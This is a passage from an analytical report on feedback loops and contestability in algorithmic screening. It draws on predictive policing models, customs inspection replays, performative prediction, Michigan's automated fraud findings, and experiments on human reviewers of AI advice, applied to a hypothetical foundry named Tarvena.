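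This campaign targets deliberate policies more than mistaken matches, and it protects people who have, or want, an account at an American bank. Tarvena neither has nor wants one. The Ohio company's bank would still lose only about $50 by wrongly stopping the foundry's payment, and the purchasing manager would lose nothing by ordering from another supplier.

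## Feedback loops: when a flag shapes its own evidence

When the purchasing manager in Ohio gives Tarvena's order to another foundry, Tarvena loses the income and also the delivery records, audits and references that the order would have produced. The next buyer who looks it up will find less in its favour. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a flag changes the data used to make later flags.

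Four such loops matter in screening. Inspectors mostly check flagged cases, so most of the violations they find are among flagged cases. Vendors copy one another's flags, and the copies look like separate confirmations. Buyers leave a flagged region, so honest firms there can no longer build a clean record. A target that doesn't answer a flag, perhaps because nobody told it, looks as if it has something to hide.

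### Violations turn up where inspectors look

Suppose 5 percent of shipments from each of two regions, North and South, break the rules. The customs database holds 10 past violations for North and 5 for South, perhaps only because an energetic officer once worked on the North desk. Each month the agency inspects 100 shipments, all from the region with more records. Inspectors find about five violations a month in North and add them to the database. After 20 months, North has about 110 records and South still has 5.

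An analyst who reads only the totals will think North is 22 times as bad as South, up from twice as bad at the start. Every new record is accurate, but inspectors have checked 2,000 shipments from North, about 1,900 of them lawful, and none from South. Dividing violations by inspections gives North's true rate of 5 percent (100 in 2,000), but South's rate can't be calculated this way without inspections there.

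A less extreme rule would divide inspections in proportion to past recorded violations. North would then get about 67 inspections a month and South 33, and inspectors would find violations in the same ratio. On average, North would have 77 recorded violations after 20 months and South 38. North would still wrongly appear twice as bad, and far more data would seem to support that conclusion.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because the data contain outcomes only for cases that somebody chose to check. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court wants to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial, but it can observe this only for defendants who are free before trial. Similarly, customs officers learn about a shipment only if they stop it.

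Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one neighbourhood and black balls for recorded crimes in another. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which is generous to the police.

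If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value, with nothing pulling it towards the correct value of one half. That value is drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 10 red balls and 5 black ones at the start, the long-run share of red is two-thirds on average, and there is only about a 9 percent chance that black ends up ahead.

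Unequal crime rates produce a runaway feedback loop. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second neighbourhood, but this can take a long time. If both neighbourhoods started with ten records, the first would still have about a quarter of all records when the second reached a million.

The drift is much faster when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. They used drug-crime data from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Based on estimated drug use in the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, one should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but within the 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

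Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police are. In the simulation, giving these reports half the weight reduced the error but did not remove it. In trade, complaints from workers and unions could have a similar effect.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If police send 90 percent of their patrols to one neighbourhood, they should discard 90 percent of the incidents that officers discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. Suppose customs sends 90 inspections to North and 10 to South, and finds on average 4.5 violations in North and 0.5 in South. Keeping a tenth of North's violations and nine-tenths of South's leaves an average of 0.45 for each region. If South gets no inspections, as in the original example, no correction can recover its violation rate.

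Work on other kinds of screening reaches the same condition. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that an insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong pattern of fraud. It proposes a weighted lottery in which investigators pick the highest-scoring claims most often, but not always, and occasionally pick the lowest-scoring ones.

An algorithm's performance is also hard to measure when the people who choose the cases know things that the database doesn't record. If officers open containers because the drivers seemed nervous, the opened containers differ from the others in a way that no software can adjust for. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values for an algorithm's performance in this situation. Getting a single figure requires assuming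 that the recorded data account for the choice of cases and that every type of case had a real chance of selection.

### Replaying customs inspections

Import records from three African countries offer a rare chance to see what selective checking misses. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) obtained them through a collaboration with the World Customs Organization for *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*. The lead researcher, Sundong Kim, also works on BACUDA, the organisation's project to build fraud-detection software for customs agencies. Most customs offices inspect perhaps 1 to 5 percent of imports, but officials in these countries had inspected nearly everything. The researchers therefore knew which items were fraudulent and could replay several years of imports under any inspection rule, hiding the results for items the rule would have skipped.

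Each replay started with a month of data. The simulated inspection rate then fell from 100 percent to 10 percent, and the model retrained every week on the items selected for inspection. Pure targeting inspected the items the model rated most suspicious. The mixed strategy used 90 percent of inspections on those items and 10 percent on items chosen at random. The last two columns below give the extra tax each strategy recovered, as a share of what a perfect choice of items would have recovered.

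| Country | Import items | Fraud rate | Pure targeting | With 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In countries M and N, the random inspections made little difference. In country T, the performance of pure targeting fell sharply, which Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in trade, such as a clothing category in which one supplying country displaced two others after 2017. The model kept selecting familiar kinds of cases, and in five years it selected goods from only 1,392 of the country's 133,000 importers. More sophisticated methods of choosing the exploratory items barely improved on random choice in country T, at about 57.5 percent of the possible revenue.

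In country T, pure targeting and a mixed strategy each inspected about 411,000 items. The fraud rates that Kim and colleagues report for each group of items imply that roughly 12 percent of the items chosen by pure targeting were fraudulent, against 28 percent for the mixed strategy. The mixed strategy therefore inspected about 66,000 fewer lawful items, even though some 94 percent of its exploratory picks were lawful. The 255,000 items that only pure targeting chose had a fraud rate of 5.9 percent, which is below the country's average, so officers could have found more fraud by choosing that many items at random.

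Exploratory inspections also found offenders whom the model had never selected. One importer brought in 59 consignments over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected. An exploratory inspection then caught a fraud, and the retrained model caught later ones. Kim and colleagues counted 1,652 importers with this pattern of scattered frauds. Targeting alone led to inspections of only 74 of them.

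*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with a different targeting model, added a fourth country, C. The best share of random inspections was 20 percent in country C and 10 percent in country T. In countries M and N it was zero, so the small gains there in the earlier test did not recur. In the last six months of the country T data, pure targeting was slightly less precise than choosing every item at random.

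Mai and colleagues then tested a method that adjusts the share of random inspections as trade changes and as the model's hit rate rises or falls. Among goods from new importers in country T, it recovered 13.2 percent of the possible revenue, compared with 1.1 percent for pure targeting. In country C the gap was much smaller, 39.5 percent compared with 34.6 percent.

So the loop did serious damage where trade was changing quickly and almost none where it was stable. Trade screened for forced labour and sanctions probably resembles country T's more, because people evading the rules change their routes and company names. But the experiments concerned customs fraud, and *GraphFC* (2023), a later study, notes that the most common form of such fraud is understating the value of goods. An officer can often discover that by opening a box and checking prices. Opening a box of pump housings won't reveal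 who smelted the aluminium, so a random check for forced labour would cost far more and might still produce no answer.

### One flag counted three times

Suppose a vendor flags Tarvena's metal trader after reading a newspaper article, and two other vendors buy or copy its data. A bank that subscribes to all three sees three flags and treats them as agreement among experts. If the bank then closes the trader's account and the first vendor learns of it, that vendor may count the closure as further evidence and raise the trader's risk score.

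How much several flags should raise suspicion depends on whether their sources are independent. Suppose the trader has a 5 percent chance of dealing in tainted metal, and a vendor is five times as likely to flag a guilty trader as an innocent one. One flag raises the chance to about 21 percent, and three independent flags would raise it to about 87 percent. If two of the three are copies of the first, they add nothing and the chance is still 21 percent, but a bank that counts flags will act as if it were 87 percent.

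Copying also makes errors hard to remove. The first vendor may correct its record while the copies remain, and if it later checks its data against the other two vendors, it may put the flag back. A bank could guard against this by recording where and when each flag originated, and by counting all flags that trace back to the same article as one. This is how the loop could work, but measuring how often vendors copy one another would require their own records.

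### When buyers leave a region

When buyers leave a region, it can look riskier and even become riskier. Suppose a minority of the factories in a district use coerced workers. A vendor grades the district as high risk, and the foreign buyers who paid for audits leave. A year later, few factories there have a recent audit, and a scoring system that treats missing documents as a warning sign raises the district's score again.

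Now suppose that 40 of the 80 honest factories depended on those buyers and have closed or moved. Of the 60 factories left, 20 use coerced workers, so the true rate has risen from 20 to 33 percent. The vendor's higher score has become accurate, partly because its earlier score drove honest firms away.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. They use the example of a bank that thinks a borrower might default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. In their notation, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

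θ* = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

In other words, retraining such a model on new data gives back the same model.

The paper gives an example with a biased coin, which translates easily into loans. Suppose 70 percent of a certain group of borrowers would default if the bank gave them a neutral score of 50, and every 10 points above that raises their default rate by 2 percentage points because their loans cost more. A bank that starts with data from the neutral period predicts 70 percent and charges accordingly, and 74 percent default. It retrains the model, which now predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75 percent. An auditor who compares the two will find nothing wrong, although the score itself has raised the default rate by 5 percentage points.

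The stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one. In this example, when error is measured after the prediction has influenced borrowers, the model with the smallest average squared error predicts a default rate of about 83 percent, and about 77 percent of borrowers default. The prediction is too high, but it pushes the default rate further from 50 percent, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. A bank that aims only for accuracy therefore has no reason to undo the harm its score causes.

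Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the world. Otherwise retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that a broad class of methods that update a model continually as data arrive also converges to stability. A stable model can still be a bad one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, judged by the outcomes it brings about.

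Predictions can also become wrong because people act on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both these predictions and those that come true because people act on them. If customs flags one shipping route, smugglers may move to another, leaving the original route less risky than its score indicates. A flag can also lead a factory owner to stop using coerced workers, as supporters of strict screening hope. That outcome helps the honest factories only if somebody checks again, and buyers who have left have little reason to.

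### When silence counts as guilt

Silence can be real evidence. Suppose customs writes to 1,000 flagged firms, 50 of which (5 percent) are guilty. Guilty firms stay silent 80 percent of the time and innocent ones 20 percent of the time, so silence is four times as common among the guilty. The agency hears nothing from 40 guilty firms and 190 innocent ones. The chance that a silent firm is guilty is 40 / 230, or about 17 percent. In general, Bayes' rule gives

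P(guilty | silent) = P(silent | guilty) × P(guilty) / P(silent)

The agency would be right to look harder at the silent firms, though about five in six of them are innocent. Of the firms that reply, 10 are guilty and 760 are innocent, so a reply lowers a firm's chance of guilt from 5 percent to 1.3 percent.

If the agency sends no letters, all 1,000 firms are silent, guilty and innocent alike, so the chance of guilt stays at 5 percent. Tarvena's failure to dispute a score it has never seen is therefore not evidence about its aluminium. If the agency notifies only some of the firms, the chance of guilt given silence falls between 5 percent and the figure for full notice.

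| Share of flagged firms that get a letter they can answer | Chance that a silent firm is guilty |
|---|---|
| All | 17% |
| Half | 7% |
| One in ten | 5.3% |
| None | 5% |

A client that assumes everybody got the letter will use 17 percent in every row. The mistake grows if its software treats each month without an answer as fresh evidence. Multiplying the odds by four every month would take a firm from 5 percent to 17, then 46, then 77 percent in three months, although nobody wrote to it and nothing else changed.

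The factor of four is a guess. A small foundry may ignore a letter because nobody there reads English or because a lawyer would cost more than the order is worth, while a large offender may have staff to send prompt, plausible replies. If guilty firms answer more often than innocent ones, a failure to reply should lower suspicion.

### Michigan's unanswered fraud findings

A benefits system in Michigan provides a large-scale test of whether decisions that nobody appeals are correct. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud by people claiming benefits and to impose penalties, often without staff involvement. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports on investigators' later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency had reversed 85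 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 70 percent overall. It was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Treating the lack of an appeal as an admission of fraud would therefore have been wrong about seven times in ten. Only 4,955 other cases from the period had gone through an appeal, so most findings went unappealed, whether they were right or wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher error rate of 93 percent, but that came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

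A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people received benefits they should not have had but did not intend to commit fraud. The difference between the computer's 85 percent and the 44 percent for cases with an investigator may also be partly due to the kinds of cases that went to investigators.

An earlier release, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose a worker earns $9,000 in the first nine weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the last four. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $692 a week, so she appears to have earned money in the four weeks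 for which she reported none. Her last payslip would have cleared this up. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and got new information. In a further 7.5 percent, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision, and nobody had considered it until the review. In these two groups, which total more than 1,500 cases, the claimant's account changed the result once someone considered it.

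Many claimants may never have seen the questions. The Associated Press (2017) described a 2015 class-action lawsuit alleging that the agency sent the questions to online accounts that claimants did not see, then treated the claims as improper. The agency's records would show only that it had sent a question and received no answer.

If a developer had trained a new fraud model on the computer's 40,195 unappealed findings, about 34,000 of its examples of fraud would have been wrong. The developer would have had no warning, because unappealed findings look like the most reliable ones. Michigan could discover the errors because it had a file on everyone it had accused and could ask employers for weekly wages and telephone the claimants. A bank that relies on a vendor's score for Tarvena has no comparable file, and the vendor has never spoken to anyone at the foundry.

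### Measuring the loops in trade and sanctions screening

None of these studies measured a feedback loop in sanctions or forced-labour screening. They concern simulated police patrols, customs fraud and unemployment benefits. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists fields in which researchers have studied selective labels, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit and financial auditing. The list does not include sanctions or forced labour, but it is not presented as complete.

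Merrill Lynch's sampling of alerts below its score threshold comes fairly close to evidence of a feedback loop, because staff looked at cases that the system would have ignored. The sampling showed that the score missed things, but not that earlier flags had caused the misses.

To find out whether a flag has shaped its own evidence, a researcher would need past scores as well as current ones. Studying copied flags would require dated records from several vendors, including the original source of each flag, to show whether a correction at one vendor reaches the others. Studying departing buyers would require audits and orders for similar factories before and after a change in a district's grade. A study of silence could start with simpler records of whether anyone sent each flagged firm a notice, whether it arrived and whether the firm had any way to answer.

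## What contestability means, and how it differs from explanation, recourse and human review

Contestability is a target's ability to argue that a client's decision was wrong when the client made it, and to have it reversed by someone with the power and the duty to do so. A target therefore has nothing to contest until a client acts on the target's score. Claimants in Michigan got something close to contestability, years late, when the benefits agency reviewed tens of thousands of old fraud findings and reversed most of them.

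### Remedies that leave the payment frozen

An explanation gives the reason for a decision. Suppose the Ohio company's bank has frozen a payment to Tarvena because Tarvena's name resembles Tarvina's. The bank might tell Tarvena that its name scored 94 against a sanctioned party's, above the threshold of 85. Tarvena would then know why the payment was frozen, but the money would stay frozen unless somebody agreed to compare the two firms' registration numbers.

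Recourse is a target's ability to get a better decision in future by changing its own features or conduct. Tarvena could print its registration number on every invoice, trade under another name, or buy metal from a trader that has no supplier in Xinjiang. Any of these might protect next month's payment. But recourse leaves the freeze unchallenged and makes the foundry adapt to the bank's mistake. It can also reward bad conduct, as when an employer avoids a flag by refusing to hire Uyghurs.

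Human review means that a person checks the software's output. A second analyst may read the same fields in the alert as the first and reach the same conclusion, without having to ask Tarvena anything.

Higher accuracy reduces the number of targets who need a remedy, but it does not help those the software still wrongly flags. An analyst who has heard that the new software is good may even be slower to doubt it.

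A challenge can fail at several points even when the target knows the reason for the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five, which apply to the frozen payment as follows.

| What the target lacks | Tarvena's case |
|---|---|
| A reason | The bank says only that it cannot process the payment |
| Evidence to test the reason | The bank mentions a name match but won't say which details it compared |
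| A place to bring the evidence | Tarvena has its registration papers, but the bank deals only with its own customers |
| Standards for judging it | The bank reads the papers, but has no rule on what clears a name |
| A remedy | The bank agrees that the firms are different, and next month's payment sets off the same alert |

Stewart argues that most research and regulation addresses only the missing reason. He coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, people who obtained at least some of the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it doesn't prove that people won because they had the evidence. He coded all the cases himself, and a target that never learns of its score would not appear among them.

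### Two meanings of a correct decision

To reverse a wrong decision, people need to agree on what would make it wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge a decision by the decision maker's own aims. Suppose a client wants to drop suppliers whose goods contain Xinjiang aluminium. Tarvena might think this is a bad policy, but it can also accept the policy and argue that its goods contain no Xinjiang aluminium.

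Let y be 1 if a target *i* has the property that the client cares about and 0 if it doesn't. A decision of 1 means that the client drops the target, and 0 means that it keeps it. The normatively correct decision matches the truth:

d*(i) = y(i)

The client can't observe y, so it relies on features x, such as country, product and trader. Let p(x) be the true probability that a target with those features has the property, and τ the threshold above which the client acts. The epistemically correct decision is the one that the features justify:

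d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The client doesn't know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of the features, x̃, which may contain errors. Its actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose 100 foundries have the same features as Tarvena, 40 of them use Xinjiang metal, and the client drops any foundry whose estimated risk is above 0.3. Dropping Tarvena is epistemically correct, because its estimated risk is 0.4. If Tarvena is one of the 60 foundries that don't use Xinjiang metal, dropping it is also normatively wrong, because it punishes an innocent firm.

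Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically contestable if it differs from what the true features justify, and normatively contestable if it differs from the truth. They consider normative contestability the stronger ground for reversal. It is also harder to establish, because clients use scores when they cannot observe the truth.

### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

Many researchers hope that software that explains a model's output will help people contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three widely used methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, which shows whether each feature pushes the score up or down near that case. Anchors finds a rule, such as "aluminium from this trader", under which nearby cases almost always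 get the same decision.

In one of their examples, a model trained on German credit data rejected an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted her had she asked for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make somebody a safer borrower, so the model made a mistake. But the mistake may be the acceptance at 1,382, in which case the bank was right to reject her.

They prove the general point with a small invented model that adapts easily to screening. Let x be the share of a trader's metal that comes from Xinjiang, and suppose the chance that a foundry's goods contain some of it is also x. The client wants to drop foundries for which this chance is above 0.5. Its faulty software estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it drops foundries when x is between 0.25 and 0.75 but keeps them when x is above 0.75.

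| Method | Foundry's x | What the foundry learns | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.70 | With slightly more Xinjiang metal, the client would have kept it | Foundries above 0.75, which the client should drop |
| LIME | 0.60 | More Xinjiang metal lowers its score | Its estimate, which is 0.8 instead of 0.6 |
| Anchors | 0.55 | The client drops every foundry between 0.25 and 0.75 | Foundries between 0.25 and 0.5, which the client should keep |

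In each row the foundry has found a real fault, but the client was still right to drop the foundry because its true chance is above 0.5. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly for some similar case, and a model "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is wrong for one. Most models make such errors, so finding one is weak evidence that the disputed decision is wrong. The argument also assumes that the target's common sense is right, and it may be wrong.

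### Three kinds of evidence that justify a reversal

When equally good models disagree about a case, the decision can be partly a matter of luck. Suppose a vendor trains 100 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. All perform about equally well, but 60 would drop Tarvena and 40 would keep it. Either 40 or 60 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about Tarvena. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

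Name matching is a simple example. At a threshold of 90, Tarvena is flagged under Jaro-Winkler, with a score of 94, but cleared under edit distance, with a score of 86. If the bank has no reason to prefer one formula, the flag is weak grounds for freezing the money.

Such disagreement can be common. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to predict admission to a selective American university, using slightly different years of data. The models were similarly accurate overall, but put 73.2 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Agreement between models proves much less, since 100 models trained on the same one-sided inspection records may all make the same mistake.

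The most familiar ground for a challenge is wrong input data. Suppose a vendor's record lists the Xinjiang smelter as Tarvena's direct supplier, and the software gives a score of 0.7. With the correct record, which shows a trader in between, the same software gives 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3. If Tarvena can prove the error, the client must either reverse its decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own software. Tarvena can only make this argument if it can see the record and find out what score the corrected one would get.

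Facts that the software doesn't consider can change which decision is justified, even when the model and the data are both sound. Suppose Tarvena's furnace logs and the mill certificates for its ingots trace every batch to a smelter in Norway, but the software has no field for furnace logs. Among foundries with Tarvena's recorded features, 40 in 100 use Xinjiang metal. Among those that also have such records, the figure might be 2 in 100. If e is the extra evidence, the justified decision changes from d(x) = 1 to d(x, e) = 0.

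Freiesleben and colleagues support this with the principle of total evidence, which is that people should base beliefs on everything they know. They also prove that an ideal model with more evidence makes no more wrong decisions on average than one with less. This result holds at a threshold of 0.5 but can fail at the lower thresholds common in screening. Suppose each of 200 foundries has a 25 percent chance of using Xinjiang metal. At a threshold of 0.3, the client keeps them all and is wrong about 50. New evidence then splits them into 100 foundries with a 35 percent chance and 100 with a 15 percent chance. The client drops the first group, wrongly in 65 cases, and keeps the second, wrongly in 15, making 80 mistakes in total. The extra evidence still helps by the client's own standard, because a client that sets a low threshold considers a miss worse than a false positive. But general fact-gathering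 can hurt innocent targets as a group, and the case for hearing Tarvena is stronger because its evidence bears on Tarvena alone.

### How much proof a target needs

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), the philosophers Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish a triggering standard, which is enough evidence to start a review, from an overturn standard, which is enough to reverse the decision, and they adopt the triggering standard. This is less demanding than the approach of Freiesleben and colleagues, who start from a similar idea but look for evidence that should change the decision itself.

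This difference matters to the Uyghur family with the fabric shop in Istanbul. Suppose they learn that a client would have kept buying from them if the owners' names had been Turkish. For Huang and Grote, this can be enough to demand a review, since an owner's ethnicity is not a legitimate reason to drop a supplier. In the framework of Freiesleben and colleagues, it shows only that the client treated two nearly identical shops differently and so made a mistake somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside as an ethical question that other researchers have covered, and would not deny that the family has a complaint.

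Huang and Grote still doubt that counterfactuals, as clients now provide them, will help much. A model can have many true counterfactuals for one decision, and a client may choose the least embarrassing. It might truthfully tell the shop that a longer trading history would have saved the order, which would not help the shop's complaint. The number of checks needed to test every combination of improper features also grows quickly, from seven for three features to 31 for five. For simple errors in the data, Huang and Grote recommend asking the person whether the record is right.

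The two accounts also assume different relationships between the two sides. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both want the same thing, because a bank would like to lend to people who will repay. They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial and leave those for later work. Huang and Grote assume an adversarial relationship, in which the institution may prefer that nobody finds its error. Tarvena's position has some of both. The Ohio company does not want to lose an honest foundry, but it has three others to choose from and may not want to spend a day reading furnace logs.

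### Are targets owed a hearing?

In American constitutional law, a government that takes away a person's liberty or property generally owes them notice and a chance to be heard. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argued that government software was eroding this protection. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, argued for a right to challenge decisions by AI, including those of private companies. European data protection law already has such a right for some automated decisions, though Kaminski and Urban call it "barely articulated".

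The argument for a hearing has four premises:

1. The decision can do the target serious harm.
2. The decision may be wrong.
3. The target knows facts that could expose the mistake and that the client lacks.
4. Asking the target costs little compared with the harm.

If all four hold, the client should hear the target before it acts, or soon afterwards.

Serious harm is easy to show when a foundry with 140 employees loses its largest customer. There is no serious harm when an analyst clears an alert in a few minutes, so the argument doesn't require a hearing for every flag. Harm to a region can be far greater, as the infant deaths near Congo's mines suggest, but the people harmed have never heard of the score. Some workers may lose their jobs when buyers leave, while a coerced worker may suffer because buyers stay, and so may want the client to act on the flag.

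Records can show that a flag on a supplier is wrong. A region's grade is wrong if abuse is rarer than the grade implies, perhaps because the vendor counted newspaper articles instead of cases. A flag based on workers' Uyghur names is wrong about an engineer who applied for her job in Shanghai, but may be right about a colleague whom officials sent there.

The premise about knowledge is strongest for a supplier, since Tarvena has its own furnace logs and its customers do not. But Tarvena may not know which records matter until someone tells it what the suspicion is. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with a headache, who knows his daily habits but not which of them explains the pain. The trader also holds part of the evidence and may refuse to share it. The engineer in Shanghai knows better than anyone whether she chose her job, but if the question came through her employer, she would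 give the same answer whether she was free or frightened.

The earlier example supports the premise about cost, provided that clients ask only when they are about to act. Analysts at the bank with a million customers failed to clear 100 innocent people. If writing to each of them and reading the reply costs $200, the bank spends $20,000. If 40 of them can clear themselves and each would otherwise have lost $20,000, the letters prevent $800,000 in losses. The bank pays for the letters but the customers get the benefit, so the bank may not send them unless the law requires it. A letter can also warn a guilty customer. A worker under state coercion may be punished for answering, and in that case the premise fails altogether.

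### Who may speak for a region

A region has no single owner or manager who could reply for it. Xinjiang's government is the most obvious candidate, but it is accused of running the labour programmes. The workers know the most but are the least able to speak. A trade association speaks for factory owners, whose interests may conflict with the workers'. Uyghur groups abroad can speak freely, but many of their members left years ago and cannot inspect a factory.

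American law has long treated judgments about whole groups differently from judgments about individuals. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Denver's property owners had no constitutional right to individual hearings when the state raised tax valuations across the whole city. The Court reasoned that too many people were affected in the same way, and that their protection was the political process. By this reasoning, nobody should expect a hearing on a regional risk grade, though a vendor could publish its sources and accept corrections from anyone with evidence.

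The reasoning changes when a client uses the grade to drop a particular supplier, because a judgment about a group then becomes a decision about one firm, which may differ from the rest of the group. Citron made a related point about government software, which can set policy and decide individual cases in the same step. So a factory should be able to show that it is an exception, even if it can't dispute the grade. This would help few factories in Xinjiang, because outsiders can't easily verify their claims.

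None of the four premises explains why a private company should owe a hearing to a firm with which it has no contract. Stewart offers three reasons: American law already makes companies give notice and handle disputes over credit reports, people who depend on a decision often have few alternatives, and companies that let people contest decisions find their own errors. These reasons apply better to a loan or a job than to an order for pump housings. The Ohio company could drop Tarvena tomorrow for a cheaper foundry, and nobody would think it owed Tarvena a hearing.

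One answer is that an accusation does harm that a price comparison does not. If the Ohio company leaves over price, the next buyer learns nothing bad about Tarvena. If it leaves over suspected forced labour and a vendor hears of it, the departure may become evidence in somebody else's score. On this view the company's duty is fairly narrow. It may buy from whomever it likes, but if it acts on an accusation against a supplier, it should let the supplier respond.

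### Experiments on human reviewers

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how well people correct the output of software they check. Banks and agencies often argue that such checks make a separate hearing unnecessary.

In a hiring experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people work through 1,526 scenarios. In each, they read five résumés and chose three candidates to interview. Some had recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants did too, up to 90 percent of the time. The recommendations sometimes swayed even people who thought them poor. Participants had four minutes per scenario and no real vacancy to fill, so the experiment may overstate the effect in an office.

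Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. An earlier EU Policy Lab account of the study (2024) reports that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Together, the two accounts suggest that the professionals failed more because they could not tell good advice from bad than because they deferred to the AI.

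*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the task nearest to compliance work. It asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82 percent of mistyped figures and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. Participants rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to supply the right ones.

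A compliance analyst has more training than these participants, but faces a similar mix of easy and hard questions. The analyst can easily see that "Tarvena" and "Tarvina" differ by a letter, but needs the rules to work out whether two sanctioned shareholders together own half of a company, or whether metal from a mixed warehouse counts as coming from Xinjiang.

Studies of experts in real institutions found much less deference. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of their two models' scores admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the data are also compatible with a rise of about one point, which would be substantial at a university that admitted 5.4 percent of applicants.

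Judges often overrule risk scores, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance so far, though nearly all the research comes from a few American tools and courts.

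The admissions officers and judges had material from the person concerned, which most screening analysts lack. Applicants write essays, and defendants or their lawyers usually speak in court. This may partly explain why the scores influenced them so little, although they also had more experience and more at stake than volunteers in an online test. More information doesn't help everyone. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some used facts outside the score to beat the algorithm. Others did worse than it, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses predicted little.

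Some banks may soon have less human review. In Huyut's test on synthetic customers, language models sent far fewer alerts to second-level review than a fixed rule applying the same policy. Their stated reasons were usually correct. Adopting them would save a bank's analysts a great deal of work, but the analysts would see fewer of the cases.

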